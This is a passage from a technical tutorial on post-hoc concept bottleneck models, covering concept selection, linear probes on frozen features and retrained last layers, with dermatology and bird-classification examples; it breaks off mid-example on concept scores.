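# Post-hoc concept bottleneck models: converting a trained network with linear probes and a retrained last layer

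## Concept bottlenecks and the reason to convert a trained network

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model (post-hoc CBM) is a classifier that bases its predictions on properties people can name, such as "striped" or "red wing". Its builders take a trained neural network, leave it unchanged, fit a small detector for each property to the network's internal numbers, and train a new final layer whose only inputs are the detectors' outputs. A user can then see which properties produced a prediction and correct any that the model got wrong. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) introduced the approach and called its version PCBM. Other versions followed, and *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) uses "post-hoc CBM" for the whole class and "PCBM" for the 2022 method only.

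### Features, concepts and labels

A network that sorts close-up photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant computes its answer in layers. Starting from the pixels, each layer turns one list of numbers into the next, and the numbers between the pixels and the answer are called hidden features. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, ends with 2,048 channels of these features, none of which has a name. The part of the network that computes the final features is called the backbone, and $f(x)$ is the vector of final features it produces for an image $x$.

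The last layer follows the backbone and is the simplest part of the network. For each class, it multiplies every feature by a weight and sums the products, then it turns the sums into probabilities. Alain and Bengio (2016) explain in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that training pushes the earlier layers to produce features that such a linear rule can separate. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of raw image data. The printout holds more information, but only the photograph is useful to someone who needs to recognize the danger and run.

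A concept is a property that people can describe in ordinary language and mark on an image. For example, dermatologists look for blue-white veils and irregular streaks, both warning signs of melanoma. *Dermoscopy of early melanomas* (Tognetti, Cartocci et al., 2021) defines a blue-white veil, also called a blue-whitish veil, as an irregular blue blotch under a whitish haze like ground glass. Irregular streaks are brownish to black lines of uneven length and thickness at the edge of the lesion. In the seven-point checklist, a scoring scheme for suspicious lesions, a veil adds two points and irregular streaks add one, according to the review *Dermoscopy of Melanoma and Non-melanoma Skin Cancers*.

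A classifier that works through concepts has to combine several, because no single concept settles the diagnosis. Tognetti and colleagues showed 106 experienced dermatologists images from a set of 268 early melanomas that were hard to tell from atypical moles. Depending on the part of the body, the dermatologists reported a veil in 34 to 41 percent of evaluations and irregular streaks in 41 to 47 percent.

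A concept label records whether one concept, such as a veil or irregular streaks, is present in one image. It is separate from the task label, which here is "benign" or "malignant". The derm7pt image collection has both kinds. In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020) took 823 melanomas and moles from it, of which 182 are labeled as having a veil and 237 as having irregular streaks. These labels are judgments, and Lucieri and colleagues note that doctors disagree markedly about whether a given concept is present.

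### A model that predicts concepts first

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a question that a radiologist might have about a model that grades arthritis from knee x-rays. If the model were told that there is no bone spur, would it still predict severe arthritis? An ordinary network offers no place to enter that information. Their concept bottleneck model (CBM) does, because it consists of two parts in series. A concept predictor $g$ turns the image into one score $s_k$ for each concept $k$, and a label predictor $h$ turns the scores into the prediction $\hat{y}$:

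$$x \;\rightarrow\; s = g(x) \;\rightarrow\; \hat{y} = h(s)$$

Nothing else about the image reaches $h$. Koh and colleagues build such a model by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and adding a loss term that trains each unit to predict its concept label $c_k$. They compare three ways of training the two parts.

Independent training keeps them apart. For the lesion classifier, $g$ would learn to detect veils and streaks from images, while $h$ would learn the diagnosis from the doctors' own concept labels. The two meet only at test time, when $h$ receives predicted scores with errors in them that its training data did not contain. Sequential training removes that mismatch: $g$ comes first, and $h$ then learns from the outputs of $g$. Joint training fits both at once by minimising, over the training images $i$,

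$$\sum_i \Big[ L_y\big(h(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_k L_k\big(g_k(x_i),\, c_{ik}\big) \Big]$$

Here $L_y$ measures the error on the task label, $L_k$ measures the error on concept $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept errors. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, training becomes that of an ordinary network, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, it approaches sequential training.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on 36,369 knee x-ray records with ten concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The knee task is to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3, so its error is given as root mean square error.

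| Training | What $h$ learns from | Error, bird species | Error, knee grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concept labels | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | outputs of the finished $g$ | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | outputs of $g$ while $g$ is still learning | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | (no concepts) | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the knee x-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. Joint training lost the least accuracy because it can adjust the concept scores to help predict the species. However, this can also make the scores match their concepts less closely. With $\lambda$ at 0.01 on the x-rays, the match was so loose that replacing the scores with the true concept values made the predictions slightly worse.

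### What a bottleneck costs

A CBM needs a label for every concept on every training image, which is expensive. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 detectors for traits such as hair colour and glasses. They needed at least 500 positive and 500 negative examples per trait, or 65,000 labels in total, and called collecting them the main bottleneck in training. They paid online workers, kept only labels on which three people agreed, and gathered over 125,000 in a month for less than $5,000. Anyone can judge whether a person wears glasses, but it takes a dermatologist to judge whether a skin lesion has a veil.

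Koh and colleagues could simplify the bird labels by taking a majority vote within each species and giving every bird of that species the same 112 labels. This would fail for skin lesions because some melanomas have a veil and others do not. HAM10000, the lesion image dataset that Yuksekgonul and colleagues use, has diagnoses but no concept labels, so nobody can train an ordinary CBM on it without adding them.

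In partial defence, Koh and colleagues argue that a doctor who has to look at an image anyway can add a few concept labels with little extra effort, and that good concepts can reduce the number of images needed. On the knee x-rays, a sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it, but it had no such advantage on the bird images.

The other drawback is lower accuracy. If the evidence that a lesion is malignant is missing from the list of concepts, $h$ cannot use it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that this loss of accuracy weakens the incentive to use CBMs, because the people who would deploy one often already have a more accurate network.

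Conversion mainly eases the demand for concept labels. The labels no longer have to be on the task's own training images, and far fewer are needed. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted each detector on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. For 112 bird concepts that makes 11,200 labels, as many as a CBM would need for 100 fully labelled photographs. A CBM trained on the same frozen backbone with every training image labelled identified 62.9 percent of the birds correctly, against 58.8 percent for the converted model and 61.2 percent for the original network. But the CBM needed about 20 times as many labels as the converted model to reach similar accuracy. The comparison covers only one dataset and one rather weak backbone, but the difference in labels is large enough to make the direction of the result believable.

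### Correcting one case and changing the rule

A bottleneck gives the user two different handles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last layer of the lesion classifier computes

$$2\,s_{\text{veil}} + 1\,s_{\text{streaks}}$$

and predicts "malignant" when the total exceeds 1.5. A lesion arrives with $s_{\text{veil}} = 1$ and $s_{\text{streaks}} = 0$, so the total is 2 and the prediction is "malignant". A dermatologist sees that the supposed veil is a reflection from the lamp and sets $s_{\text{veil}}$ to 0. The total drops to 0 and the prediction becomes "benign". This is an intervention: the user replaces one or more concept scores for a single input. The next patient's lesion goes through exactly the same rule as before.

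Now suppose the clinic decides that the model relies too heavily on veils in general and makes a weight edit, lowering the weight from 2 to 1. The total for the first lesion is then 1, even with the mistaken score left in, and the prediction is "benign". The model also predicts "benign" for every other lesion with a veil and no streaks, including any melanomas. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who drew the distinction, had a different use in mind for weight edits. In their example, all the training photographs of tables contained a dog, and a user can set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero.

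Both interventions act only on the model, not on the world outside it. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Supplying the correct value for swelling can still improve the predicted grade, because a concept only has to be informative for the label predictor to use it.

### From attribute classifiers to converted networks

Researchers used named properties to make predictions before the term "concept bottleneck" existed. In the same year as Kumar and colleagues' face detectors, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, used 85 attributes to describe 50 kinds of animal. They wanted to recognise animals from a description alone, without any training images of them. They also pointed out that a system can learn its attributes beforehand on unrelated images,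 and post-hoc conversion relies on this too. Neural networks trained straight from pixels to labels soon beat these systems on accuracy. According to Koh and colleagues, this left the impression that one had to choose between accuracy and concepts.

A separate line of work measured networks without changing them. Alain and Bengio fitted linear classifiers, which they called probes, to the features at each layer. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last block. These probes predicted the network's own classes, but Alain and Bengio noted that one could fit probes to any other label.

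*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) represents a concept as a vector in the space of a trained network's hidden features. An analyst collects examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and some random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to tell their hidden features apart. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, $v_k$. The network needed no retraining, and in some experiments 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. Lucieri and colleagues applied the method to an existing lesion classifier and concluded that its features encode the dermatologists' concepts.

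Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, repeat a common warning that a probe may pick up a correlation the network never uses. Koh and colleagues raise a different objection, that even a direction that predicts a concept well does not show how to change that concept alone. For example, moving $f(x)$ along $v_{\text{veil}}$ may also change the reading for streaks, since the vectors of related concepts are often far from perpendicular, as Kim and colleagues found. The original last layer also responds to everything else the move changes, whether or not it has a named concept.

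PCBM avoids this problem by replacing the original last layer with one that receives only the concept scores, so a user can change $s_{\text{veil}}$ without changing $s_{\text{streaks}}$. This answers the objection arithmetically, but $s_{\text{veil}}$ may still not measure veils. In Koh and colleagues' tests, linear probes on an ordinary network got 9 percent of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 3 percent for a CBM. The converted model's accuracy can't settle the question either, because Schmalwasser and colleagues show that random directions in place of concept vectors can do nearly as well on the task.

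### The conversion in four steps

The basic design has changed little. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) still use a frozen network, a linear or similar classifier for each concept, and a simple model on top.

1. **Choose the concepts.** Yuksekgonul and colleagues took eight from derm7pt, the blue-whitish veil among them. Bogani and colleagues kept to six per task so as not to overload their users.
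2. **Fit the probes.** Run the labelled example images through the frozen backbone and fit a linear probe for each concept to the features $f(x)$. Each probe supplies a concept vector $v_k$, and from then on a concept score $s_k$ for any new image.
3. **Retrain the last layer.** Compute the scores for the task's own training images, which need only their diagnoses, and fit new weights $w$ that predict the diagnosis from the scores.
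4. **Let users inspect and correct.** In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' lesion model, veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks had the largest weights for "malignant", in line with medical knowledge. A user who disagrees can intervene on one image or edit a weight for all of them, though in Bogani and colleagues' studies with 705 participants the benefit depended on a task that felt difficult, concepts that were easy to identify, and people who actually used the controls.

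## Choosing the set of concepts

### Complete and incomplete sets

A concept set is complete for a task when the true values of its concepts carry all the information about the label that the task needs. In terms of probabilities, the concept values $c_1, \dots, c_K$ of an image must predict its label $y$ as well as the image itself does:

$$P(y \mid c_1, \dots, c_K) = P(y \mid x)$$

Two bird species that are equally common in the photographs might have the same values for all three concepts in a list: red wings (present), long beak (absent) and spotted breast (present). Every bird then reaches the last layer as the same row of values, (1, 0, 1), and the model is right half the time whichever species it picks. More photographs and better probes don't help. A fourth concept helps only if the species differ in it. Adding "yellow eye ring", which only one species has, raises the attainable accuracy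 from 50 to 100 percent, but adding "black feet", which both have, leaves it at 50.

A model that sees only the true concept values does best by choosing the most common label for each combination $c$ of values, so its accuracy cannot exceed $\sum_c \max_y P(y, c)$. Adding more concepts does not by itself raise this limit. If two classes have the same values for all of a thousand concepts, the model cannot tell them apart. Seven yes-or-no concepts can be enough in principle to distinguish 100 classes, since they have 128 combinations.

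A converted model can exceed this limit because it uses probe scores instead of the concepts' true values. A score is a decimal number that may carry information about the species beyond the concept it is named for (leakage). Even with a complete set of concepts, a linear last layer may misclassify some cases. If a lesion were malignant exactly when it had one of two signs but not both, the two signs would determine every diagnosis, but no weighted sum of them with a single threshold would classify every case correctly.

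Some classes differ in ways that are hard to put into words, which can lead to errors in a model that relies on named concepts. In *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found such errors in a model with thousands of concepts, and give the example of two snake species that differ only in fine patterns.

### Lists that people compiled

The eight dermatology concepts that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used come from a checklist that doctors had already narrowed to signs relevant to the diagnosis. Several are opposites, such as typical and atypical pigment networks or regular and irregular streaks, so the list includes evidence for both benign and malignant diagnoses. With these eight concepts, the converted model came close to the original network's performance on HAM10000.

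Attribute datasets offer longer lists. The 112 bird concepts are those predominantly present in at least ten of the 200 species (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*). This rule keeps the list manageable, but it discards traits that only a few species share, which may be the traits that distinguish those species from the others.

Many tasks have no existing list of concepts, so the builder has to borrow one. Broden merges four image datasets and has labels for over 1,190 objects, parts, colours, scenes and textures. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took 170 concepts from it, including "dog", "snow", "stripes" and "blurriness", and applied them to CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 everyday classes.

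They also tried ConceptNet, an open knowledge graph that links words by named relations. For each class name, they collected every term connected to it by one of five relations: what the thing has, what it is a kind of, what it is part of, what properties it has and what it is made of. "Truck" leads to "bumper" and "roof", and "dog" to "animal" and "canine". CIFAR-100 yielded 527 terms. ConceptNet has no example images, so they could not fit probes. Instead, the concept vector $v_k$ for each term was its vector from CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space. Both runs used CLIP's image encoder as the backbone.

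| Concepts for CIFAR-100 (2022) | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Broden, vectors from labelled images | 170 | 0.520 |
| ConceptNet, vectors from text | 527 | 0.600 |
| Original model, no concepts | none | 0.701 |

The second list recovered 8 of the 18 points that the first had lost. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that the Broden concepts could not separate the finer classes, which is plausible, since "snow" and "blurriness" do little to distinguish an otter from a beaver. But the ConceptNet list is also longer, its terms relate to these classes, and its vectors come from text, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from a more complete list. A run with 527 general concepts from Broden would have helped to separate these effects.

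### Lists written by a language model

Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the knowledge graph with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. For every class they asked it for the most important features for recognising the thing, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. They ran each prompt twice, pooled the answers and put them through five filters:

1. Delete any concept longer than 30 characters.
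2. Delete concepts whose text vectors are too close to a class name (cosine similarity above 0.85).
3. Delete concepts too close to another concept on the list (above 0.9).
4. Delete concepts that CLIP does not find in the training images.
5. After fitting the concept scores, delete those that the backbone's features cannot reproduce well.

The second filter shows that completeness alone does not make a list of concepts useful. A list of the class names is perfectly complete, but its explanations only restate the prediction, as in "this is a cat because it is a cat".

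GPT-3 proposed 177 concepts for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Three were too long, including "white spots on the fur (in some cases)", and 142 survived all the filters. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, the filters cut 9,087 concepts to 4,380. When Oikarinen and colleagues switched off only the third filter, which removes near-duplicates, 6,515 concepts remained, over 2,000 more. The filters made the list easier to read and reduced computation, as intended, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only slightly lower with all of them (86.3 percent) than with none (86.6 percent).

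On CIFAR-100, with the same backbone as PCBM, a list of 824 concepts gave 65.1 percent accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues report that GPT-3's lists worked better for their method than ConceptNet's. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still takes its 143 concepts for CIFAR-10 and 892 for CIFAR-100 from the lists they generated in 2023.

A language model writes a concept list without looking at the images. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) object in *Concepts from Representations* that the list therefore includes properties no photograph shows, such as the taste of a food. The prompt about things seen around an object can also produce concepts that belong to the background. GPT-3's answers vary from run to run and may omit something important. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend working with a human expert and, for medical datasets that already have concept labels, using those labels instead.

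A builder would like to spot a bad list before training on it, because accuracy afterwards may not expose it. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, got over 85 percent on a 100-class version of ImageNet with random strings in place of concepts. They propose a check that needs no training. CLIP or a similar model rates how well each concept matches an image, a softmax turns the ratings into proportions $p_k$ that sum to one, and the entropy

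$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

measures how evenly they spread. Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out, as they should if the list suits the images. A second version first averages the ratings over all the images of a class. The check can reveal an irrelevant list, but it cannot certify a complete one, since two species may share the same few outstanding concepts. Entropy also tends to rise with the number of concepts, so it is safest to compare lists of equal length.

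### Directions found first and named afterwards

The approaches so far start with a list of words and rely on the frozen features to encode the concepts they name. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) question whether anyone can know this in advance. They first use an algorithm to find a set of directions that can approximately reconstruct the features of many images, and people or models then interpret those directions. In one test, they erased the saw blade from a photograph of a chainsaw, and the image's similarity to one of the discovered directions dropped sharply, which suggests that this direction represents the blade.

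Gong and colleagues built a full conversion method, PCBM-ReD, on this idea. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each feature vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. For each direction, a vision-language model describes the 20 images that activate it most strongly. A second language model condenses the descriptions into candidate names and scores them from 1 to 10, giving high scores only to names that refer to something visible, help tell the classes apart and do not describe the background. PCBM-ReD keeps the names that score above 6 and uses CLIP's text vector for each name as the concept vector $v_k$, in place of the discovered direction.

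This leaves a large pool with many overlaps. To pick a subset $S$ from it, Gong and colleagues minimise the error in rebuilding the features of $N$ sample images from the concept vectors:

$$\min_{S} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \min_{\beta_i} \; \Big\| f(x_i) - \sum_{k \in S} \beta_{ik}\, v_k \Big\|^2$$

Trying every subset would take too long, so the algorithm is greedy. At each step, it adds the concept that most reduces the remaining error, skipping any whose vector is an exact linear combination of those already chosen. For a new image, the coefficients $\beta_{ik}$, which the full method keeps sparse, serve as the image's concept scores.

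In tests averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the bird photographs, accuracy rose with the number of concepts and nearly levelled off at about 300, though 50 were enough for reasonable accuracy. Greedy selection beat both random choice and k-means clustering at every size, with the widest margin for small sets, where each wasted choice matters more. With the same selection procedure, the discovered concepts also did better than a list from a language model and a list of common dictionary words. The discovered concepts did worse when they came from a different image encoder than the one being converted, which supports Schrodi and colleagues' suspicion that a list has to suit the network as well as the task.

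Over eleven datasets, PCBM-ReD nearly matched a linear classifier on CLIP's features, averaging 86.97 percent against 87.38. On CIFAR-100, with the older CLIP backbone that PCBM had used, the figures were 70.03 and 70.10. But the explanations behind these results are long, because the procedure allows each image at least 650 non-zero concept scores. The main backbone's shared space has only 768 dimensions, so that many concept vectors can reconstruct most of a feature vector whatever their names mean. The small gap in accuracy is therefore weak evidence for the quality of the concepts. Better evidence comes from a survey in which 39 volunteers rated explanations for photographs from five datasets. They found PCBM-ReD's concepts easier to see in the image than those of an earlier method that used lists from a language model, although the earlier method scored higher on food. The volunteers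 rated only the few top concepts for each image, not the hundreds used in the prediction.

### Short lists, long lists and noisy concepts

If accuracy keeps rising with the number of concepts, it may seem wise to include everything. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, worked out when this is a mistake. They compare a linear classifier trained on the concept scores with one trained on all the features. Their result has the form

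$$R_{\text{concepts}} = (1 - a)\,R_{\text{features}} + b\,\varepsilon$$

where $R$ is the expected error on new data. The quantity $a$ grows as the list gets shorter. The misspecification $\varepsilon$ measures how much of the ideal classifier lies in directions that no combination of the concept vectors can reach, which makes it a geometric counterpart of incompleteness. Its coefficient $b$ grows with the number of training examples.

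When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the concept model has the lower error, and its advantage grows as the list shrinks, because a classifier with fewer inputs has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in a small training set. With plenty of data, this advantage matters less and omissions from the list matter more. A redundant concept is the worst kind to add, because it lengthens the list without reducing $\varepsilon$. The derivation assumes that features scatter evenly in all directions and that labels follow an exact linear rule, so it indicates the direction of each effect but can't be used to calculate a list's ideal length.

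A short list can also keep out unwanted cues. Suppose all the dogs in the training photographs are outdoors and all the cats are indoors. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar show that the resulting bias grows with the overlap between a concept's vector and the vector for the setting, and vanishes only if the two are perpendicular. A concept like "whiskers" should overlap less with "indoors" than "sofa" does.

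Their analysis adds a condition that has nothing to do with length: the model must be able to recognise the concepts. If a concept's true values have variance $\sigma^2$ and the measurement adds noise with variance $\sigma_u^2$, the last layer learns only a fraction

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

of the proper weight. Noise as large as the signal halves it. The error spreads to the weights of the other concepts too, including those that the model measures perfectly.

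Noisy concepts are common. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted linear models to the features of an ordinary ResNet18, much as a post-hoc conversion does, and compared how well these models detected concepts with how well a network detected the classes. They used normalised average precision, which measures how reliably true examples rank at the top, adjusted for how common they are. The median was 7.6 percent for the Broden concepts and 37.5 percent for the scenes that people use them to explain. For birds, it was 2.3 percent for concepts and 65.9 percent for species. The scene "bathroom" scored 43.3 percent, while the concepts "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" scored 39.9, 18.8 and 11.1 percent.

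The measure is harsh on the bird concepts because it treats each as if it occurred in one image out of 200, when many are far more common. The classes also had an advantage because the network was trained to recognise them. Still, for scenes the gap remained when Ramaswamy and colleagues switched to features from a scene-trained network. If a network detects bathrooms better than toilets, it probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by detecting toilets, and a "toilet" score may partly reflect whether the image shows a bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes. That would remove most of the concepts on the usual lists, so it is more realistic to test each probe and drop the worst.

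A concept's vector depends on the images used to define it as well as on the concept's name. For 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same frozen network to fit one vector on images from ADE20k and another on images from Pascal, both parts of Broden. Each set of vectors detected its concepts well on images from its own dataset, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. One likely cause is that the datasets differ in what else they contain. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 percent of the Pascal images and 0.5 percent of the ADE20k images. In a separate test, "dog" was important in explanations of the network's "cornfield" predictions when the explanations were based on Pascal, but not when they were based on ADE20k. Taking a concept list from an existing dataset therefore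 also means accepting that dataset's version of each concept, and Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing images that resemble the network's own training data.

### How many concepts people can use

In the same study, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested such explanations on 125 people recruited online. The participants saw photographs with a list of concepts, ticked the concepts present, and then guessed which of four classes the model had predicted.

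| Shown to participants | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images only | (no concepts) | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Quadrupling the number of concepts made people slower and less thorough, and did not help them predict the model's output. When asked how they would trade simplicity against correctness, 82 percent preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6 percent preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation should use fewer than 32. Nobody was tested on more than 32, so this limit is based more on stated preferences than on measured failures. The participants also knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for a bug might tolerate more concepts.

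By this standard, the 112 bird concepts are too many, and the 4,380 for ImageNet are far too many. A sparse last layer helps somewhat. Oikarinen and colleagues tuned theirs so that each class depends on only 25 to 35 concepts. But different classes depend on different concepts, and Schrodi and colleagues found that on ImageNet an average of 4,238 out of 4,521 concepts still influenced the decision about a single image. Their own model has a gate that sets weak scores to zero, leaving about 21 of 3,000 concepts active per image. The gate and a related training measure together lowered accuracy only slightly, from 79.6 to 79.0 percent, compared with 80.9 percent for the original network.

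However, someone still has to check 3,000 names, and duplicates make corrections harder. If a list contains both "blue-white veil" and "bluish haze", the last layer can divide the weight between them in almost any proportion, and a dermatologist who sets one to zero leaves the other active. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) shorten the list. Like Gong and colleagues, they select concepts greedily from the directions found by a sparse autoencoder. But at each step they compare the current concepts' predictions with those of an ordinary classifier on the same features, and add the concept that best explains the difference. This suits the purpose better than choosing concepts to reconstruct the features, because a direction may account for much of the variation between images and have no bearing on the label.

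On five of six image datasets, AnyBottle needed 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on the whole dictionary, with accuracy close to that of the ordinary classifier. The few dozen concepts that remain are few enough for people to check every name. Checking is important because the selection closely imitates the ordinary classifier, including any shortcut it has learned.

The sixth dataset contained skin lesions in seven classes. For three of the everyday datasets, 27 concepts or fewer were enough to reach 90 percent of the model's full accuracy. The skin lesion dataset required 135, and more than twice as many to reach 98 percent. Stammer and colleagues attribute this to difficult, unbalanced classes and a weak classifier to learn from. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did well with eight concepts, but on the easier task of telling benign lesions from malignant ones, so the two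 numbers are not directly comparable. Automatic naming is also at its weakest on skin lesions. Gong and colleagues found that general vision-language models struggle to describe skin tumours in the proper terms, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP represents concepts like the blue-white veil unreliably. Where doctors have already agreed on a short list of concepts, that list is a better starting point.

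## Fitting linear probes on the frozen features

After choosing the concepts, the builder has to locate each one in the network's features. For the lesion classifier, that means finding a vector $v_{\text{veil}}$ such that images with a veil lie further along it than images without one. Because the backbone stays frozen, this only requires fitting a small classifier to a table of numbers.

### From example images to a vector

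The builder starts with positive and negative examples of the concept (Yuksekgonul and colleagues use 50 of each) and runs each image through the backbone once. With ResNet-50, 100 images produce a table of 100 rows and 2,048 columns. Each row also has a label $t_i$, which is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. The builder then fits the probe using only the table and labels.

PCBM then fits a linear support vector machine (SVM) to the table. An SVM looks for a flat boundary, $v \cdot f(x) + b = 0$, with the positive examples on one side, the negative examples on the other and as wide a gap as possible between them. It does so by minimising

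$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|v\|^2 + C \sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - t_i\,(v \cdot f(x_i) + b)\big)$$

The gap extends $1/\|v\|$ to each side of the boundary, so the first term favours a wide gap by keeping $v$ short. The second term penalizes every example that lies inside the gap or on the wrong side, and $C$ sets the size of the penalty. The example commands that Yuksekgonul and colleagues published with their code list five values of $C$, from 0.001 to 10. The command for the bird concepts also sets the number of samples to 100 instead of 50.

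Logistic regression, the usual alternative to an SVM, models the probability that the concept is present as $\sigma(v \cdot f(x) + b)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Examples far from the boundary have no influence on an SVM and very little on a logistic regression, so the two often give similar directions. If the concept is a grade, such as the severity of joint narrowing, linear regression replaces the classifier.

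Whichever method the builder uses, they keep only $v$, which becomes the concept vector $v_k$. This vector is perpendicular to the boundary, because any two points $p$ and $q$ on the boundary satisfy $v \cdot (p - q) = 0$. Moving along $v$ is therefore the shortest path from "absent" to "present".

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) describes a probe's performance as a proxy for how well the features encode the concept. This works only if performance is measured on images that the probe was not fitted on. In 2,048 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 100 points perfectly, even if their "veil" and "no veil" labels were assigned at random. Perfect accuracy on the fitting images is therefore no evidence that the features encode veils.

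### Averages and words in place of a classifier

A cheaper way to find a direction is to average the features of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples and subtract:

$$v_k = \mu_k^{+} - \mu_k^{-}$$

*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) uses a close variant, the vector from the average of all the examples to the average of the positive ones, scaled to length 1. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the overall average lies halfway between the two group averages, so the direction is the same as before.

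Schmalwasser and colleagues also work out when this shortcut matches a trained classifier. Fisher's linear discriminant uses the direction $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_k^{+} - \mu_k^{-})$, where $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary within each group. If the features vary equally in every direction, $\Sigma^{-1}$ only changes the vector's length, so Fisher's method and the shortcut give the same direction. An SVM finds the same direction as Fisher's method applied only to the support vectors, the examples that touch or violate the margin. When there are far more features than examples, most examples become support vectors. Real features do not vary equally in every direction, and Schmalwasser and colleagues call their own assumptions strong.

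The shortcut still did well in their tests, which used eight image networks and compared 60 images of each Broden concept with 60 random images from ImageNet. The SVM runs finished within four days on seven of the networks. The averaged vectors were one or two percentage points more accurate than the SVM's on six of those, and three points less accurate on the seventh. On ResNet-50, computing a vector took 1.1 seconds on average with the shortcut and 135 with the SVM. The speed matters less for a post-hoc CBM, because an SVM is also quick on 2,048 features, while these tests used layers with hundreds of thousands of numbers per image.

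Stability is a better reason to consider averages. Schmalwasser and colleagues refitted each vector 30 times with the same positive images and new random negatives. On ResNet-50, the SVM vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.40, compared with 0.82 for the averaged vectors. Part of this advantage is expected, since new negatives only shift the overall average, while the SVM is retrained with a randomised procedure. But the similarity between the two methods' vectors was 0.84, so refitting the SVM with new negatives changed its direction more than switching to averages did.

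A trained classifier can use one feature to correct another, which a difference of averages cannot do. Suppose the first feature of a lesion image is the veil signal plus glare from the lamp, $c + d$, and the second is the glare alone, $d$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves $c$, so a well-trained classifier has weights in the direction $(1, -1)$. Adding a veil changes only the first feature, so if glare is equally common with and without a veil, the difference of averages points along $(1, 0)$. A score along that direction mixes veil and glare.

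*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) treats this as a fault of classifiers because their weights predict a concept accurately but model the direction of its signal poorly. The paper proposes vectors that follow the signal and disregard distractors such as the glare. Such vectors suit methods that push features along $v_k$ to see the effect. A post-hoc CBM only computes scores from the features, so weights that cancel the glare work better for it. However, the good results for plain averages suggest that 100 examples are often too few to learn such weights.

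PCBM used CLIP's text vectors for the ConceptNet terms, and these need no example images. *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, a reproduction of the PCBM paper by Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues, upheld the claim that the method can do without labelled concept data. But the backbone has to be CLIP's image encoder or another one that shares an embedding space with text, which rules out most networks that a hospital might already own. A text vector also has no intercept, and a builder with no labelled images cannot measure whether the vector for "blue-whitish veil" detects veils.

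### The concept score

PCBM turns each vector into a score for a new image by

$$s_k = \frac{f(x) \cdot v_k}{\|v_k\|^2}$$

Geometrically, one drops a perpendicular from the point $f(x)$ to the line through $v_k$ and counts how many lengths of $v_k$ lie between the origin and the foot of the perpendicular. Suppose the lesion network had only two features and an image gave $f(x) = (3, 1)$. With a veil vector of $(1, 1)$ and a streaks vector of $(-1, 1)$, the scores are

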